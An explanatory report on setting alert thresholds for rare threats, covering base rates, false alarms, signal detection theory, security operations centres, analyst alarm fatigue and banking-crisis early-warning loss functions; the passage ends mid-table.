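# Watching large systems for rare threats: false alarms, missed threats and alert thresholds

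## Why most alarms about rare threats are false

Many institutions watch a large number of harmless events to find a few dangerous ones. Banks screen payments for money laundering, network operators search computer traffic for intruders, and financial regulators check the figures of hundreds of banks for one that is about to fail. The supervisor is whoever watches the system and decides when to raise an alarm or step in. Supervisors work from indirect evidence, such as the size of a transfer, an odd pattern of log-ins or a ratio on a balance sheet. This evidence is noisy because harmless customers sometimes do strange things and criminals look ordinary most of the time. The supervisor therefore picks an alert threshold, a level of suspicion above which someone will examine the case. Some decisions will be wrong wherever the threshold is set.

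When threats are rare, even a test with a low error rate can raise far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose one account in 100,000 is dangerous and a test wrongly flags 4 per cent of the harmless ones, which is a low rate for a diagnostic test. The supervisor then has about 4,000 innocent customers to look into for every dangerous account in the system. Whether that many false alarms is acceptable depends on how much harm false alarms and missed threats each do.

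### The two errors and their names

A false alarm is an alert about something harmless, and a missed threat is a real threat that raises no alert. The base rate is the share of watched events or people that are real threats. The detection rate is the share of real threats that raise an alert, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that raise one. Precision is the share of alerts that concern a real threat. A low false-alarm rate does not guarantee high precision, although people often assume it does. The false-alarm rate is a fraction of all harmless events, while precision is a fraction of the alerts alone. If real threats are rare enough, more than 99.9 per cent of alerts can be false even when the false-alarm rate is 4 per cent.

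Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, considered an investigator who must use a sample to accept or reject a hypothesis. They called rejecting a true hypothesis an error of the first kind and accepting a false one an error of the second kind. If the hypothesis is "this account is harmless", a false alarm is a type 1 error and a missed threat is a type 2 error. Their 1933 paper compares the choice between the errors to Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes a court should need to convict. They wrote that whether it is worse to convict the innocent or acquit the guilty depends on whether the punishment is death or a fine and on how dangerous released criminals are. Mathematics can show how to control the two risks, but the balance between them "must be left to the investigator".

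Economists who study financial crises often swap the usual meanings of type I and type II errors. Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, count a costly boom that arrives without a signal as a type I error and a false alarm as a type II error. Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2021) do the same in *Optimizing Policymakers' Loss Functions in Crisis Prediction*. The swap is reasonable enough if one treats the coming crisis as the hypothesis under test, but "we reduced type I errors" then means fewer missed threats in one literature and fewer false alarms in the other. This report therefore uses "false alarm" and "missed threat" from here on.

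### From the base rate to precision

Precision follows from the other three proportions by Bayes' rule, the theorem that turns the probability of the evidence given a threat into the probability of a threat given the evidence. One can derive it by counting. Write p for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate, and let the supervisor watch N accounts. Of these, pN are threats, and d × pN of the threats raise an alert. The other (1 − p)N are harmless, and f × (1 − p)N of them raise an alert as well. Precision is the number of correct alerts divided by the number of all alerts, and N cancels:

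precision = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

The same rule is easier to use in the form of odds, the chance that something is so divided by the chance that it is not:

odds that an alert is real = p / (1 − p) × d / f

The odds that an alert is real equal the odds of a threat before the alert multiplied by the strength of the test, which is how many times likelier an alert is from a threat than from something harmless. Take a test with a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 4.3 per cent. An alert from it is strong evidence, because it multiplies the odds of a threat by 21. But if the odds for an account started at 1 to 100,000, they end at about 1 to 4,800, so the account is still almost certainly harmless. For half the alerts to be real at that detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to drop to about 9 in a million. As a rule of thumb, a supervisor who wants mostly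 true alerts needs a false-alarm rate no larger than the base rate of threats.

### A million accounts and ten threats

The detection rate and the false-alarm rate can't be chosen independently, because both depend on where the threshold lies and on how well the measurement separates threats from everything else. Signal detection theory describes this connection. It grew out of radar work in the Second World War, and psychologists and physicians later adopted it. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, explain it with the pressure inside the eye, which doctors measure to find glaucoma. Diseased eyes tend to have higher pressure than healthy ones, but the two ranges overlap, so a reading in the overlap can come from either. The doctor can choose only the cut-off. Lowering it finds more glaucoma but also flags more healthy people, and raising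 it does the reverse.

Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 harmless accounts and 10 dangerous ones, and each account gets one suspicion reading. Readings for harmless accounts follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Readings for dangerous accounts have the same noise but a mean of 3. The supervisor examines every account whose reading is above the threshold. The table below shows the average results, with an extra row for a measurement that has half the noise.

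| Standard deviation of the noise | Alert threshold | Threats caught, of 10 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.72 | 9 | about 43,000 | 1 in 4,700 |
| 1 | 2.47 | 7 | about 6,800 | 1 in 960 |
| 1 | 4.26 | 1 | about 10 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.5 | 2.36 | 9 | about 1 | 9 in 10 |

With the threshold at 1.72 the supervisor catches nine threats and has to look at 43,000 harmless accounts to do it. At 4.26 the workload is trivial, and nine of the ten threats get through. No setting in between gives both a high detection rate and a short list, because among a million harmless accounts thousands will by pure chance have readings as high as a typical dangerous one. (The figures are for a single round of readings; a supervisor who repeats the exercise every day gives chance a fresh opportunity each time.)

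With half the noise, the system catches nine threats and raises one false alarm. The means have not changed, but a harmless account must now be almost five standard deviations from its mean to cross the threshold, whereas 1.72 was enough before. In a bell curve, deviations that large are about 36,000 times rarer. One way to halve the noise is to average four readings of each account, but the readings must be independent. If a restaurant looks suspicious because it takes a lot of cash, it will look suspicious at every reading, and averaging will not help.

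A separation of 3 is very good by the standards of real tests. *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory* (Scurich, John and Burns, 2022), a report funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, collects published values of the same quantity, the distance between the two means in units of the noise. The values are 0.8 for eyewitnesses identifying a face, 1.0 for tornado forecasts, 1.6 to 1.8 for cervical cancer tests, 2.0 for the PSA blood test for prostate cancer, and 1.5 to 2.7 for polygraphs, depending on the source. Common diagnostic tests mostly lie between 1 and 2, and values of 3 or more are rare. At a separation of 2, catching nine of the ten dangerous accounts would cause about 236,000 false alarms. At a separation of 1, it would cause about 611,000, which is more than half the bank's customers.

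Better evidence, where available, therefore helps more than a better-placed threshold. Swets and colleagues report an experiment in which six general radiologists read 118 mammograms, first in their usual way and months later with a checklist of features and a statistical estimate of the chance of cancer. At a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent, the aid raised the detection rate from 67 to 80 per cent. The radiologists could instead have kept the old detection rate and cut false alarms from 20 to 8 per cent. Gains of that size matter a great deal in a referral hospital, where Swets and colleagues assume about a third of the cases are cancer, but they would do little for a supervisor whose base rate is one in 100,000.

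### The curve of detection against false alarms

Engineers and physicians usually draw the trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical one. Each point on the curve represents one threshold. The strictest threshold, at which nothing raises an alert, is at the bottom left, and the most lenient, at which everything does, is at the top right. Changing the threshold selects a different point on the same curve, while improving the measurement lifts the curve towards the top left corner.

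The area under the curve summarises accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen threat has a higher reading than a randomly chosen harmless case. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect test 1. Swets and colleagues give 0.81 for the unaided radiologists, 0.87 for the aided ones and 0.82 for a statistical rule that predicts violence by discharged psychiatric patients. The bank in the example scores 0.98 and still has 43,000 false alarms. The area averages over every possible false-alarm rate, including 30 or 50 per cent, but a system that watches for rare threats is practical only at very low rates, at the far left of the curve. A vendor's figure of 0.98 may therefore be a very poor guide to how a monitoring system will perform.

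The slope of the curve at any point equals the likelihood ratio at that threshold, which is how many times more likely a reading exactly there is for a threat than for a harmless case. In the bank example, the ratio for a reading x is exp(3x − 4.5), so it is about 1.9 at a threshold of 1.72 and about 3,900 at 4.26. Neyman and Pearson proved that flagging the cases whose ratio is above a cut-off catches the most threats possible for a given false-alarm rate. Suppose a rival rule has the same false-alarm rate but flags some different readings. The readings it adds all have ratios below the cut-off, and those it drops have ratios above it. Both sets contain the same share of harmless cases, so the dropped set must contain more of the threats, and the rival catches fewer overall. With bell curves of equal width, the ratio rises steadily with the reading, so the rule becomes a single threshold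 on the reading itself.

### What a missed threat must cost

The proof says how to make the best of a given false-alarm rate. It does not say which false-alarm rate to accept, and for that the supervisor has to compare costs. Take one account, and let q be the probability, after the reading, that it is dangerous. An alert wastes the cost of a false alarm with probability 1 − q. Silence incurs the cost of a missed threat with probability q. An alert is the cheaper choice when q times the cost of a miss exceeds 1 − q times the cost of a false alarm, or

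q / (1 − q) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed threat

An alert is worthwhile when the odds of a threat exceed the loss from a false alarm divided by the loss from a miss. The loss from a miss is the harm that an alert would have averted, minus the expense of dealing with the alert. Swets and colleagues state an equivalent rule for the slope of the ROC curve and credit it to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954. The best slope is the odds against a threat multiplied by the same ratio of losses, so the threshold should be stricter when threats are rarer and looser when misses do more harm. Sarlin and von Schweinitz, in their work on policymakers' loss functions, give the example of a supervisor for whom a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, and who should therefore alert when the probability of a threat exceeds 20 per cent.

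Which of the bank's thresholds is better depends on the cost ratio, the cost of a missed threat divided by the cost of a false alarm. Lowering the threshold from 4.26 to 1.72 catches eight more threats but adds about 42,700 false alarms, or about 5,400 for each extra threat. The lower threshold is better only if a missed threat costs more than about 5,400 times as much as a false alarm. If clearing a harmless account takes $20 of an analyst's time, each missed threat would have to do more than about $108,000 of damage to justify the lower threshold.

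A threshold of 1.72 is better than a bad alternative, but it is still too low for a cost ratio of 5,400. At that ratio the rule puts the threshold at 2.47, the second row of the table, where the total cost is less than half that at either extreme. The borderline account at 1.72 has odds of only about 1 to 52,000 of being dangerous, so examining it makes sense only if a supervisor would accept 52,000 false alarms to avoid one miss. Comparing two thresholds gives the average number of extra false alarms per extra threat caught, but the best threshold depends on the number needed to catch the last one, which is always higher.

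Supervisors seldom do this calculation, but any threshold implies an answer to it. A bank that used the 5 per cent false-alarm rate conventional in statistics would be acting as if a miss were 65,000 times as bad as a false alarm, though probably nobody there had thought so. Scurich and colleagues similarly complain that aviation security officials base their decisions on unstated assumptions about the trade-off. They also had no data to estimate how well the US government's passenger risk scores separate dangerous passengers from harmless ones. The base rate is often just as uncertain. If a miss is 5,400 times as bad as a false alarm and the bank has one dangerous account instead of ten, the best threshold rises from 2.47 to 3.24, and the right number of false alarms falls from 6,800 to about 600.

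### When most alarms ought to be false

If a supervisor follows the cost rule with a cost ratio of 5,400, then 959 of every 960 alerts will be false. The threshold is still right, because any stricter one would increase losses from missed threats by more than it reduced losses from false alarms. High precision alone does not show that a threshold is right. The strictest setting in the table has by far the best precision at the full noise level, but it misses nine threats in ten. To judge a threshold, one has to know the detection rate and the cost ratio as well as the precision.

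Nesse, in *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, applies the same reasoning to anxiety, pain, cough and fever. Natural selection should set the thresholds for these defences according to how common real danger is and how much harm comes from responding needlessly or failing to respond. An animal that runs from a hundred rustling bushes loses some energy, but it can be killed if it ignores one that hides a predator. This would explain why the defences seem to go off far too easily, given that drugs can safely block much of the suffering.

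Supervisors can exploit this argument, perhaps without meaning to, because anyone who declares the harm from a miss to be enormous can defend almost any number of false alarms. The harm from a false alarm therefore needs an honest estimate too. Besides the analyst's twenty dollars, it should include a frozen account, a visit from the police, or lawful behaviour that people give up because someone is watching. The harm per false alarm may also grow as the alarms accumulate. Reviewers who have cleared thousands of harmless cases may start to skim, a response known as alarm fatigue, and a looser threshold can then lead them to catch fewer threats.

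Using more than one threshold is part of the remedy. Swets and colleagues point out that when a supervisor can choose among graded actions, each action can have its own threshold. A second look by an analyst takes little effort, so it is justified even when the odds of a real threat are low. Telling the police or another outside authority does more damage if the suspicion is false, so the notification threshold, the level of suspicion at which the supervisor tells them, should usually be higher.

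The calculation assumes that threats, like diseases, do not respond to where the cut-off is set, but attackers may find out where it is. Scurich and colleagues learned that the US Transportation Security Administration does not use a fixed cut-off to choose unvetted passengers for quicker screening. A better risk score raises a passenger's chance of selection but never guarantees it, so no attacker can count on the lighter check. In their calculations for a separation of 3, with both kinds of error weighted equally and half the passengers low-risk, a plausible degree of randomness tripled the expected share of passengers misclassified, from 7% to 22%. Their model leaves out the benefit of deterring attackers who cannot be sure of getting the lighter check.

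## Detecting intrusions in computer networks

An intrusion detection system is software that reads a computer network's records of log-ins, file accesses and connections between machines, and raises an alert when something looks like an attack. Some systems look for signatures, which are patterns known from earlier attacks, while others look for anomalies, which are anything unusual for a particular user or machine. In many organisations the alerts go to a security operations centre, a team of analysts who decide which ones to pursue. If the analysts think an alert is real, they may cut a machine off from the network, warn its owner and begin a forensic investigation.

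### Axelsson's calculation

Stefan Axelsson, a computer scientist then at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, asked how accurate an intrusion detection system has to be. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), Axelsson imagined a small installation with a couple of dozen users that produces 1,000,000 audit records a day. There are one or two attempted intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in about ten records. A single security officer, who probably has other duties, handles the alerts.

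Axelsson treats ten records as one event, so the system classifies 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. The base rate is therefore 2 in 100,000, or 20 intrusive records in a million. Bayes' rule then gives the precision for any false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Precision if the system detects every intrusion | Precision if it detects 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
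| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 every ten days | 95% | 93% |

At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, two intrusions are mixed in with 100 false alarms, and Axelsson expected that nobody would care by then when the alarm went off. For most alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate has to fall to roughly 1 in 100,000, close to the base rate of intrusions. The detection rate has much less effect on the share of alerts that are real.

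Axelsson judged that about half the alerts should be real for people to respond to them properly. He relied on research on operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships because nobody had yet run such experiments in computer security.

In 1999 Axelsson doubted that even signature systems could reach the target while detecting at least half of intrusions. In the longer version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), he compared the target with published tests and was less doubtful. The anomaly detectors had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high, and among the weaker systems of all kinds, between one in ten and one in 1,000 alerts would have been real. A few detectors came close to the target, including the best signature system in a large evaluation for DARPA, the US defence research agency. But that evaluation used simulated traffic, and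 detection rates fell sharply when the attacks were new to the systems.

### How far the assumptions hold

The figure of 1 in 100,000 depends on what one counts. Suppose the system gave one verdict per day for each of 50 machines. Two intrusions among 50 verdicts is a base rate of 4 per cent, and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100 would cause only one false alarm every two days. The task is no easier, because each verdict now covers 20,000 records, any of which might look odd. The number of false alarms per real intrusion can be compared across different units, and Axelsson recommends measuring performance that way.

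Events are also less independent than the calculation assumes. An intruder who uses a stolen account for weeks leaves far more than ten records, which gives the system many chances to detect the intrusion. Similarly, one misconfigured program can set off thousands of identical false alarms. An analyst who recognises the cause can dismiss them all at once, so a raw count of false alarms overstates the work.

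The assumed number of attacks is the weakest part of Axelsson's calculation, as Axelsson more or less admitted. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied the security centre of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois. Its systems automatically blocked about 6,800 failed attempts a day, so if failed attempts count, Axelsson's figure of two attacks a day is far too low. But the centre recorded only 227 successful attacks in twenty years, about one a month. At one intrusion a month, Axelsson's installation would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 3 million for half its alerts to be real.

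### What security centres have measured

The Illinois centre has nine staff and watches thousands of servers with more than 17,000 users. Yang and colleagues obtained 115.6 million alerts from its network monitoring tool, covering 1,329 days between 2018 and 2022. They sorted 14.4 million alerts from the last 578 days by cause. Failed attack attempts caused 27 per cent, harmless activity caused at least 49 per cent, and 24 per cent remained unexplained. Successful attacks caused 1,114 alerts, or about 1 in 13,000.

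Even that ratio overstates how useful the alerts were, because the 1,114 alerts came from three attacks, and one of those attacks produced 1,101 of them. The centre received an average of 4.8 million alerts per attack.

Network alerts also missed four of the 11 known successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, a detection rate of about 64 per cent on a very small sample. The true rate may be lower, since the sample includes only attacks that somebody eventually discovered. In all four missed cases the intruder had taken over a legitimate account, and on an open research network an intruder logging in from abroad looks much like a travelling scientist. Account owners noticed two of these attacks, and other people or tools found the rest.

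In the attack with 1,101 alerts, detection worked but was slow. In November 2021 an intruder found a database user name with no password, got in at 3.42 in the morning and downloaded files two minutes later. The first alert came at 3.44, when the captured machine began to scan other computers. An analyst recognised the attack and cut the machine off at 7.11. About a month earlier, the same intruder had scanned the network on five days and set off five alerts, but these were too weak a signal to attract attention.

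*Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen, Zambon and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial centre with similar proportions. The centre watches between 1 million and 10 million connections a day. At two of its largest customers, detection rules raised about 30 million alerts in 390 days and the centre reported 42 incidents, or about one for every 700,000 alerts. (The analysis included rules that the centre had silenced, so its analysts will have seen fewer alerts.) The alert rate was at least 7 per 1,000 connections, hundreds of times the rate Axelsson asked for, although a connection is not quite the same unit as one of Axelsson's events. The centre believed that it had missed no incidents within its remit, but it based this on customers not having reported any.

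A few rules cause most of this noise. About 80 per cent of the rules that fired did so less than once a day. But a centre cannot simply delete old rules, because ten of the 42 incidents were detected only by rules that nobody had updated for more than two years.

### Harmless events that match a rule

Analysts disagree about how many alerts are false. Kokulu and colleagues reported in 2019 that staff in security centres did not consider false alarms a serious problem, which surprised researchers. To find out why, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 for *99% False Positives* (2022). The 99 per cent in the title is one lead analyst's estimate. In the survey, one respondent estimated that 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another estimated 50 in 200.

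Much of the disagreement turned out to be about terminology. Analysts use "false positive" only for an alert that fires when nothing relevant has happened, which is a fault in the tool. They call an alert a "benign trigger" when the rule matches correctly but the activity has a legitimate explanation. One customer sold furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack that uses the same two words. Both kinds are false alarms. A better rule may fix a false positive, but fixing a benign trigger usually requires knowledge about the organisation.

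People monitoring a network often don't know which unusual activity has a harmless explanation. One team spent time investigating a surge of unusual traffic before learning that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling anyone. At a centre in Illinois, two analysts had to help researchers work through the alert categories and list the machines that had a good reason to behave oddly. Logging failures accounted for 2.6 million alerts, and tests by outside security firms that the centre had hired accounted for another 2.7 million.

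Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, tested how well analysts classify alarms and explain their decisions. They gave 12 full-time analysts at a European security operations centre six cases built from that centre's alarms, which were based on more than 30,000 logged events. The analysts classified 83 per cent correctly, but only 39 per cent of their explanations identified the actual cause. Neither experience nor confidence predicted who would explain well. Correctly dismissing an alarm for the wrong reason does no immediate harm, but that reason is a poor basis for a rule about what to ignore in future.

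Analysts at firms that monitor other companies told Alahmadi and colleagues that they pass doubtful alarms on to customers because staying silent could make them look incompetent or lead to fines. This defensive reporting gives customers more false alarms to deal with.

### Sorting alerts with AI

AI agents can now do much of an analyst's first review. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tested one on 794 cases. The agent missed 14 of 475 real attacks (3 per cent) and wrongly escalated 85 of 319 false alarms (27 per cent). By comparison, experienced human analysts under time pressure miss 10 to 15 per cent of attacks and escalate 20 to 30 per cent of false alarms, according to operational data cited in the paper.

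The second number matters more in the field. Six in ten test cases were real attacks, so 84 per cent of the alerts the agent passed on were real. When the agent passes an alert on, the odds that it is a real attack rise by a factor of about 3.6. If only 1 alert in 100 were real, fewer than 4 per cent of those passed on would be real. The Illinois centre had about 13,800 alerts a day left after automatic blocking, and an agent with the same error rates would pass about 3,700 of them to a human. The real figure could be much lower, because many alerts in the field have the same few easily recognised causes.

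The agent did worst on attacks that run malicious files, where the logs recorded too little about what happened on the machine. More detailed logs would probably improve detection of these attacks more than a better model would.

An assistant can also leave the decision to the analyst and suggest what to check. *ContextBuddy* (2025) reports that such hints cut false positives by 35 to 80 per cent on one data set and also reduced missed attacks. The analysts in that experiment were trained programs, so the result is weak evidence of how a tired person would use the hints.

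### What false alarms do to the people who watch

In 2013 attackers installed software at the US retailer Target to steal customers' card details. A $1.6 million detection tool raised an alarm, and a team in Bangalore passed it to the security centre in Minneapolis, which did nothing. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the staff may have distrusted the tool, and they note that someone had switched off its ability to delete such software automatically. This case alone cannot establish that earlier false alarms caused the inaction, although alarm fatigue is the usual explanation for ignored warnings.

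It is often claimed that frequent false alarms make analysts miss real threats, but the experimental evidence is weaker than the claim's popularity would suggest. Roden (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, asked 52 people, most of them students, to judge 50 alarms about "impossible travel", in which someone logs in to one account from two distant cities within too short a time. Participants could escalate or dismiss each alarm. In one group half the alarms were false, and in the other 96 per cent were, which left two true ones. The second group caught 98 per cent of its true alarms, while the first caught only 84 per cent. Roden concluded that constant false alarms might even make analysts better at noticing abnormal activity. However, the 98 per cent figure is based on only two true alarms per person, one of which Roden had designed to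 be obvious.

The finding did not hold in the later analysis. *Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020) and the full report, *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), both say the second group saw seven true alarms and 43 false ones, or 86 per cent false. The average times in the 2023 report match those from 2019 to the hundredth of a minute, so the sessions were evidently the same and only the classification of some alarms had changed. On the new count, the second group caught 69 per cent of true alarms on average and the first group 78 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

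The 2023 report finds that median precision fell from 80 per cent to 33 per cent, and treats this as a decline in the analysts' performance. Most of the fall can be explained by the smaller number of true alarms on the list. An analyst who catches 78 per cent of true alarms and wrongly escalates 28 per cent of false ones, roughly the average in the first group, would have a precision of 74 per cent on a list with 25 true alarms and 31 per cent on a list with seven, with no change in skill or attention.

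The second group was also slower, at 21 seconds per alarm against 16. False alarms might have caused this, since people who seldom see a true alarm may hesitate longer. However, according to Roden's thesis, a mistake with the log-in slips put an entire class of 20 students in the first group. Most of the volunteers, who took longer than the students recruited in class, ended up in the second. The 2023 report nonetheless describes the assignment as random. The groups did not differ on a workload questionnaire, but a session of less than an hour could hardly produce the fatigue of a year in the job. At 21 seconds each, the 13,800 daily alerts at Illinois would take about 80 hours, which is more hours than nine people work in a day.

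Analysts may miss a larger share of intrusions when intrusions are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did and 30 per cent when 1 in 100 did. This rise in misses is called the low-prevalence effect, and it occurs because people who rarely find anything stop looking sooner.

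Attempts to repeat the finding that people miss targets more often when they are rare have had mixed results. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect disappeared when volunteers could take back their last answer, which suggests that many had seen the target and pressed the wrong key out of habit. *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed* (Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe, 2009) reports that the extra misses remained when volunteers had the same option but harder images, including simulated baggage X-rays. The effect also appears among professionals. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped known cancers into radiologists' ordinary screening work, and the radiologists missed 30 per cent of them. In a laboratory session where half the cases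 were cancers, the miss rate was 12 per cent.

The closest test for computer security is by Sawyer and Hancock (2018), whose participants became worse at spotting malicious emails as these became rarer. According to the 2023 report of Roden's experiment, that effect appeared only when 99 per cent of the emails were harmless. If so, Roden's experiment, in which seven of 50 alerts were true, may have had too many true alerts to reveal the effect. Real centres, where true alerts are much rarer, would then have more reason to worry about missed threats than the experiment suggests.

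### What the remedies give up

The Illinois centre cut its workload most directly by letting a router block suspicious addresses automatically. The router handled 45 per cent of alerts, and about two in five of those had a harmless explanation. Some came from outside firms that scan for weaknesses, and these firms lose little if they are blocked by mistake. A company loses more if it blocks its own sales system, and most centres avoid automatic action that might interrupt business, according to Alahmadi and colleagues.

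Grouping related alerts is a less drastic way to reduce their number. The monitoring tool at Illinois merges an attacker's scan of 200 machines into one alert. When Yang and colleagues undid the merging, 14.4 million alerts became 49.5 million, so grouping had removed about 70 per cent of them. It had also discarded the list of machines that the attacker had probed. Investigators could recover the list only from connection logs, which the centre deletes after two years.

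Ranking puts the most suspicious alerts first, so analysts can work down the list until they run out of time. Yang and colleagues scored each machine each day by how unusual its combination of alerts was, and all three successful attacks they could check scored far above most machines. This is promising, but three cases are very few, and on a network of several thousand machines even the top 1 per cent would be dozens of machines to check each day. Ranking also can't help analysts find an attack that raises no alert.

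Better rules produce fewer unnecessary alerts. Teuwen and Zambon compared 182 rules and found that three kinds created significantly more unnecessary work: rules that rely on indirect signs of an attack, rules that don't limit repeated alerts, and rules that match a broad pattern in order to catch variants of an attack. The last kind shows that people who write rules face the same trade-off as people who set thresholds. A common fix is to write an exception for a program known to be harmless. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that such exceptions accumulate and persist in collections of rules, and each one can let an attacker who resembles the harmless program go undetected.

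A system can also wait for more evidence before raising an alert. One rule from 2014 looks for infected machines that try to contact nonsensical web addresses. It raises an alert only after several attempts, and at most once every two minutes. It caused almost no work and caught a kind of infection it was not written to detect. Another rule fires whenever someone requests the administrator's page of a certain web program, even if the server does not run that program. Teuwen and Zambon suggest having it check the server's reply and fire only if the visitor got in.

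As with repeated readings of a bank account, a second signal helps much only if it is independent of the first. Waiting for a second signal also delays the alert, and a rule that requires two will miss an attack that gives only one. The intruder at Illinois took two minutes to go from a connection to a download. A rule that waits for proof of success can limit what follows a break-in but cannot prevent it. Teuwen and Zambon therefore make an exception for weaknesses that are easy to exploit and would do great harm, and accept alerts about mere attempts in those cases.

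## Early warning of banking crises

In a banking crisis, so many banks fail or lose their short-term funding that the banking system can no longer lend normally. Central banks that watch for these crises have very few past cases to learn from, whereas a security centre has millions of alerts. According to *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann, 2019), the typical member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a banking crisis every 43 years. Alessi and Detken cite estimates that the crises of the early 1990s cost Sweden 11 per cent of GDP, Finland 21 per cent and Italy 22 per cent.

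Early-warning models detect conditions that tend to come before a crisis, such as fast growth in lending and house prices. They cover whole countries, unlike the daily tests of individual banks. A warning a year or two ahead gives the supervisor, usually a central bank, time to raise interest rates or make banks hold more capital. If the supervisor acts on a false warning, households and companies go without loans that would have done no harm, and the supervisor takes the blame for ending a boom.

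### From credit growth to a signal

To build a model, economists first choose how far ahead it should warn of a crisis, say six quarters. They label the six quarters before each crisis "pre-crisis" and the rest "calm", usually leaving out the crisis itself. An ideal model would raise an alert in every pre-crisis quarter and never in a calm one. With one crisis every 43 years, about 3.5 per cent of quarters are pre-crisis. That base rate is more than a thousand times the one in Axelsson's computer network, so false alarms need not far outnumber real ones. Measuring the model's accuracy is a harder problem.

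The simplest method, the signalling approach, puts a threshold on a single indicator. The model might raise an alert whenever credit growth is higher than in 80 per cent of the country's past quarters. Graciela Kaminsky and Carmen Reinhart pioneered the approach in a 1999 study of 26 banking crises and 76 currency crises between 1970 and 1995, according to *A systematic review of early warning systems in finance* (2023). They judged indicators by the ratio of noise to signal:

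noise-to-signal ratio = false-alarm rate / detection rate

An indicator that signals at random has a ratio of 1, and better indicators have lower ratios. The ratio is the inverse of the strength of a test, so an alert from an indicator with a ratio of 0.25 multiplies the odds of a crisis by four.

However, an indicator can achieve an excellent ratio by rarely raising an alert. One of the 89 indicators that Alessi and Detken tested as predictors of costly booms in asset prices measured shocks to the world's money supply. At a strict threshold, it flagged 9 per cent of the quarters before such a boom and 1 per cent of the others, a ratio of roughly 0.1. So it missed 91 per cent of the quarters before a boom. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache pointed out in 2000 that choosing thresholds by this ratio leads to many missed crises when crises are rare.

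Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache used a different kind of model, a logit, which combines several indicators into one probability. It multiplies each indicator by a weight estimated from past crises, adds the results to get a score s, and converts the score into a probability:

probability of a crisis = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

The supervisor still needs a threshold, but it is now a probability, such as 20 per cent, instead of a level of credit growth. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache were also among the first in this field to use a loss function, a formula that adds up the costs of false alarms and missed crises.

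### Loss functions and usefulness

Alessi and Detken gave the loss function a simple form. The supervisor chooses a weight θ between 0 and 1 for missed threats, and false alarms get the remaining weight:

loss = θ × share of pre-crisis periods missed + (1 − θ) × share of calm periods flagged

A supervisor with no model at all can still do one of two things. Never raising an alert misses every crisis and flags no calm period, so the loss is θ. Always raising one does the reverse, and the loss is 1 − θ. The usefulness of a model is the improvement on the better of these:

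usefulness = smaller of θ and 1 − θ, minus the loss with the model

This is a much stricter test than a noise-to-signal ratio below 1. With equal weights, the best indicator had a usefulness of 0.25 out of a possible 0.5. With θ at 0.2, 0.3 or 0.8, even the best indicators added little, because a supervisor who cares mainly about one kind of error can nearly eliminate it by always or never raising an alert.

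Alessi and Detken, who both worked at the European Central Bank, thought that central bankers' real θ was below 0.5, meaning that they were more averse to false alarms than to missed booms. A central bank that misses a boom can still cut interest rates and lend freely after the crash, whereas acting on a false alarm exposes it to public anger for having "spoiled the party".

### Why Sarlin added the base rate

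Alessi and Detken's formula weights two error rates, the share of pre-crisis periods that are missed and the share of calm periods that are flagged. If 5 per cent of periods precede a crisis, there are 19 calm periods for each pre-crisis one, so equal weights on the two rates treat one missed period as being as bad as 19 false alarms. A central banker who set θ, the weight on misses, at 0.4 in the belief that false alarms were worse would still be treating a miss as about 13 times as bad as a false alarm.

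Sarlin (2013), in *On policymakers' loss function and the evaluation of early warning systems*, put the base rate p into the formula, so that the weight μ applies to individual errors:

loss = μ × share of pre-crisis periods missed × p + (1 − μ) × share of calm periods flagged × (1 − p)

Never raising an alert now has a loss of μ × p, and always raising one has a loss of (1 − μ) × (1 − p). Sarlin also proposed stating usefulness as a share of what a perfect model would achieve. Some observations can also be given more weight than others, since missing a crisis in a large economy does more harm than missing one in a small economy.

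Suppose 5 per cent of periods precede a crisis, and a model misses 30 per cent of these and flags 20 per cent of calm periods. The table compares the measures.

| Measure | Weight on misses | Loss with the model | Loss without it | Usefulness | Share of available usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
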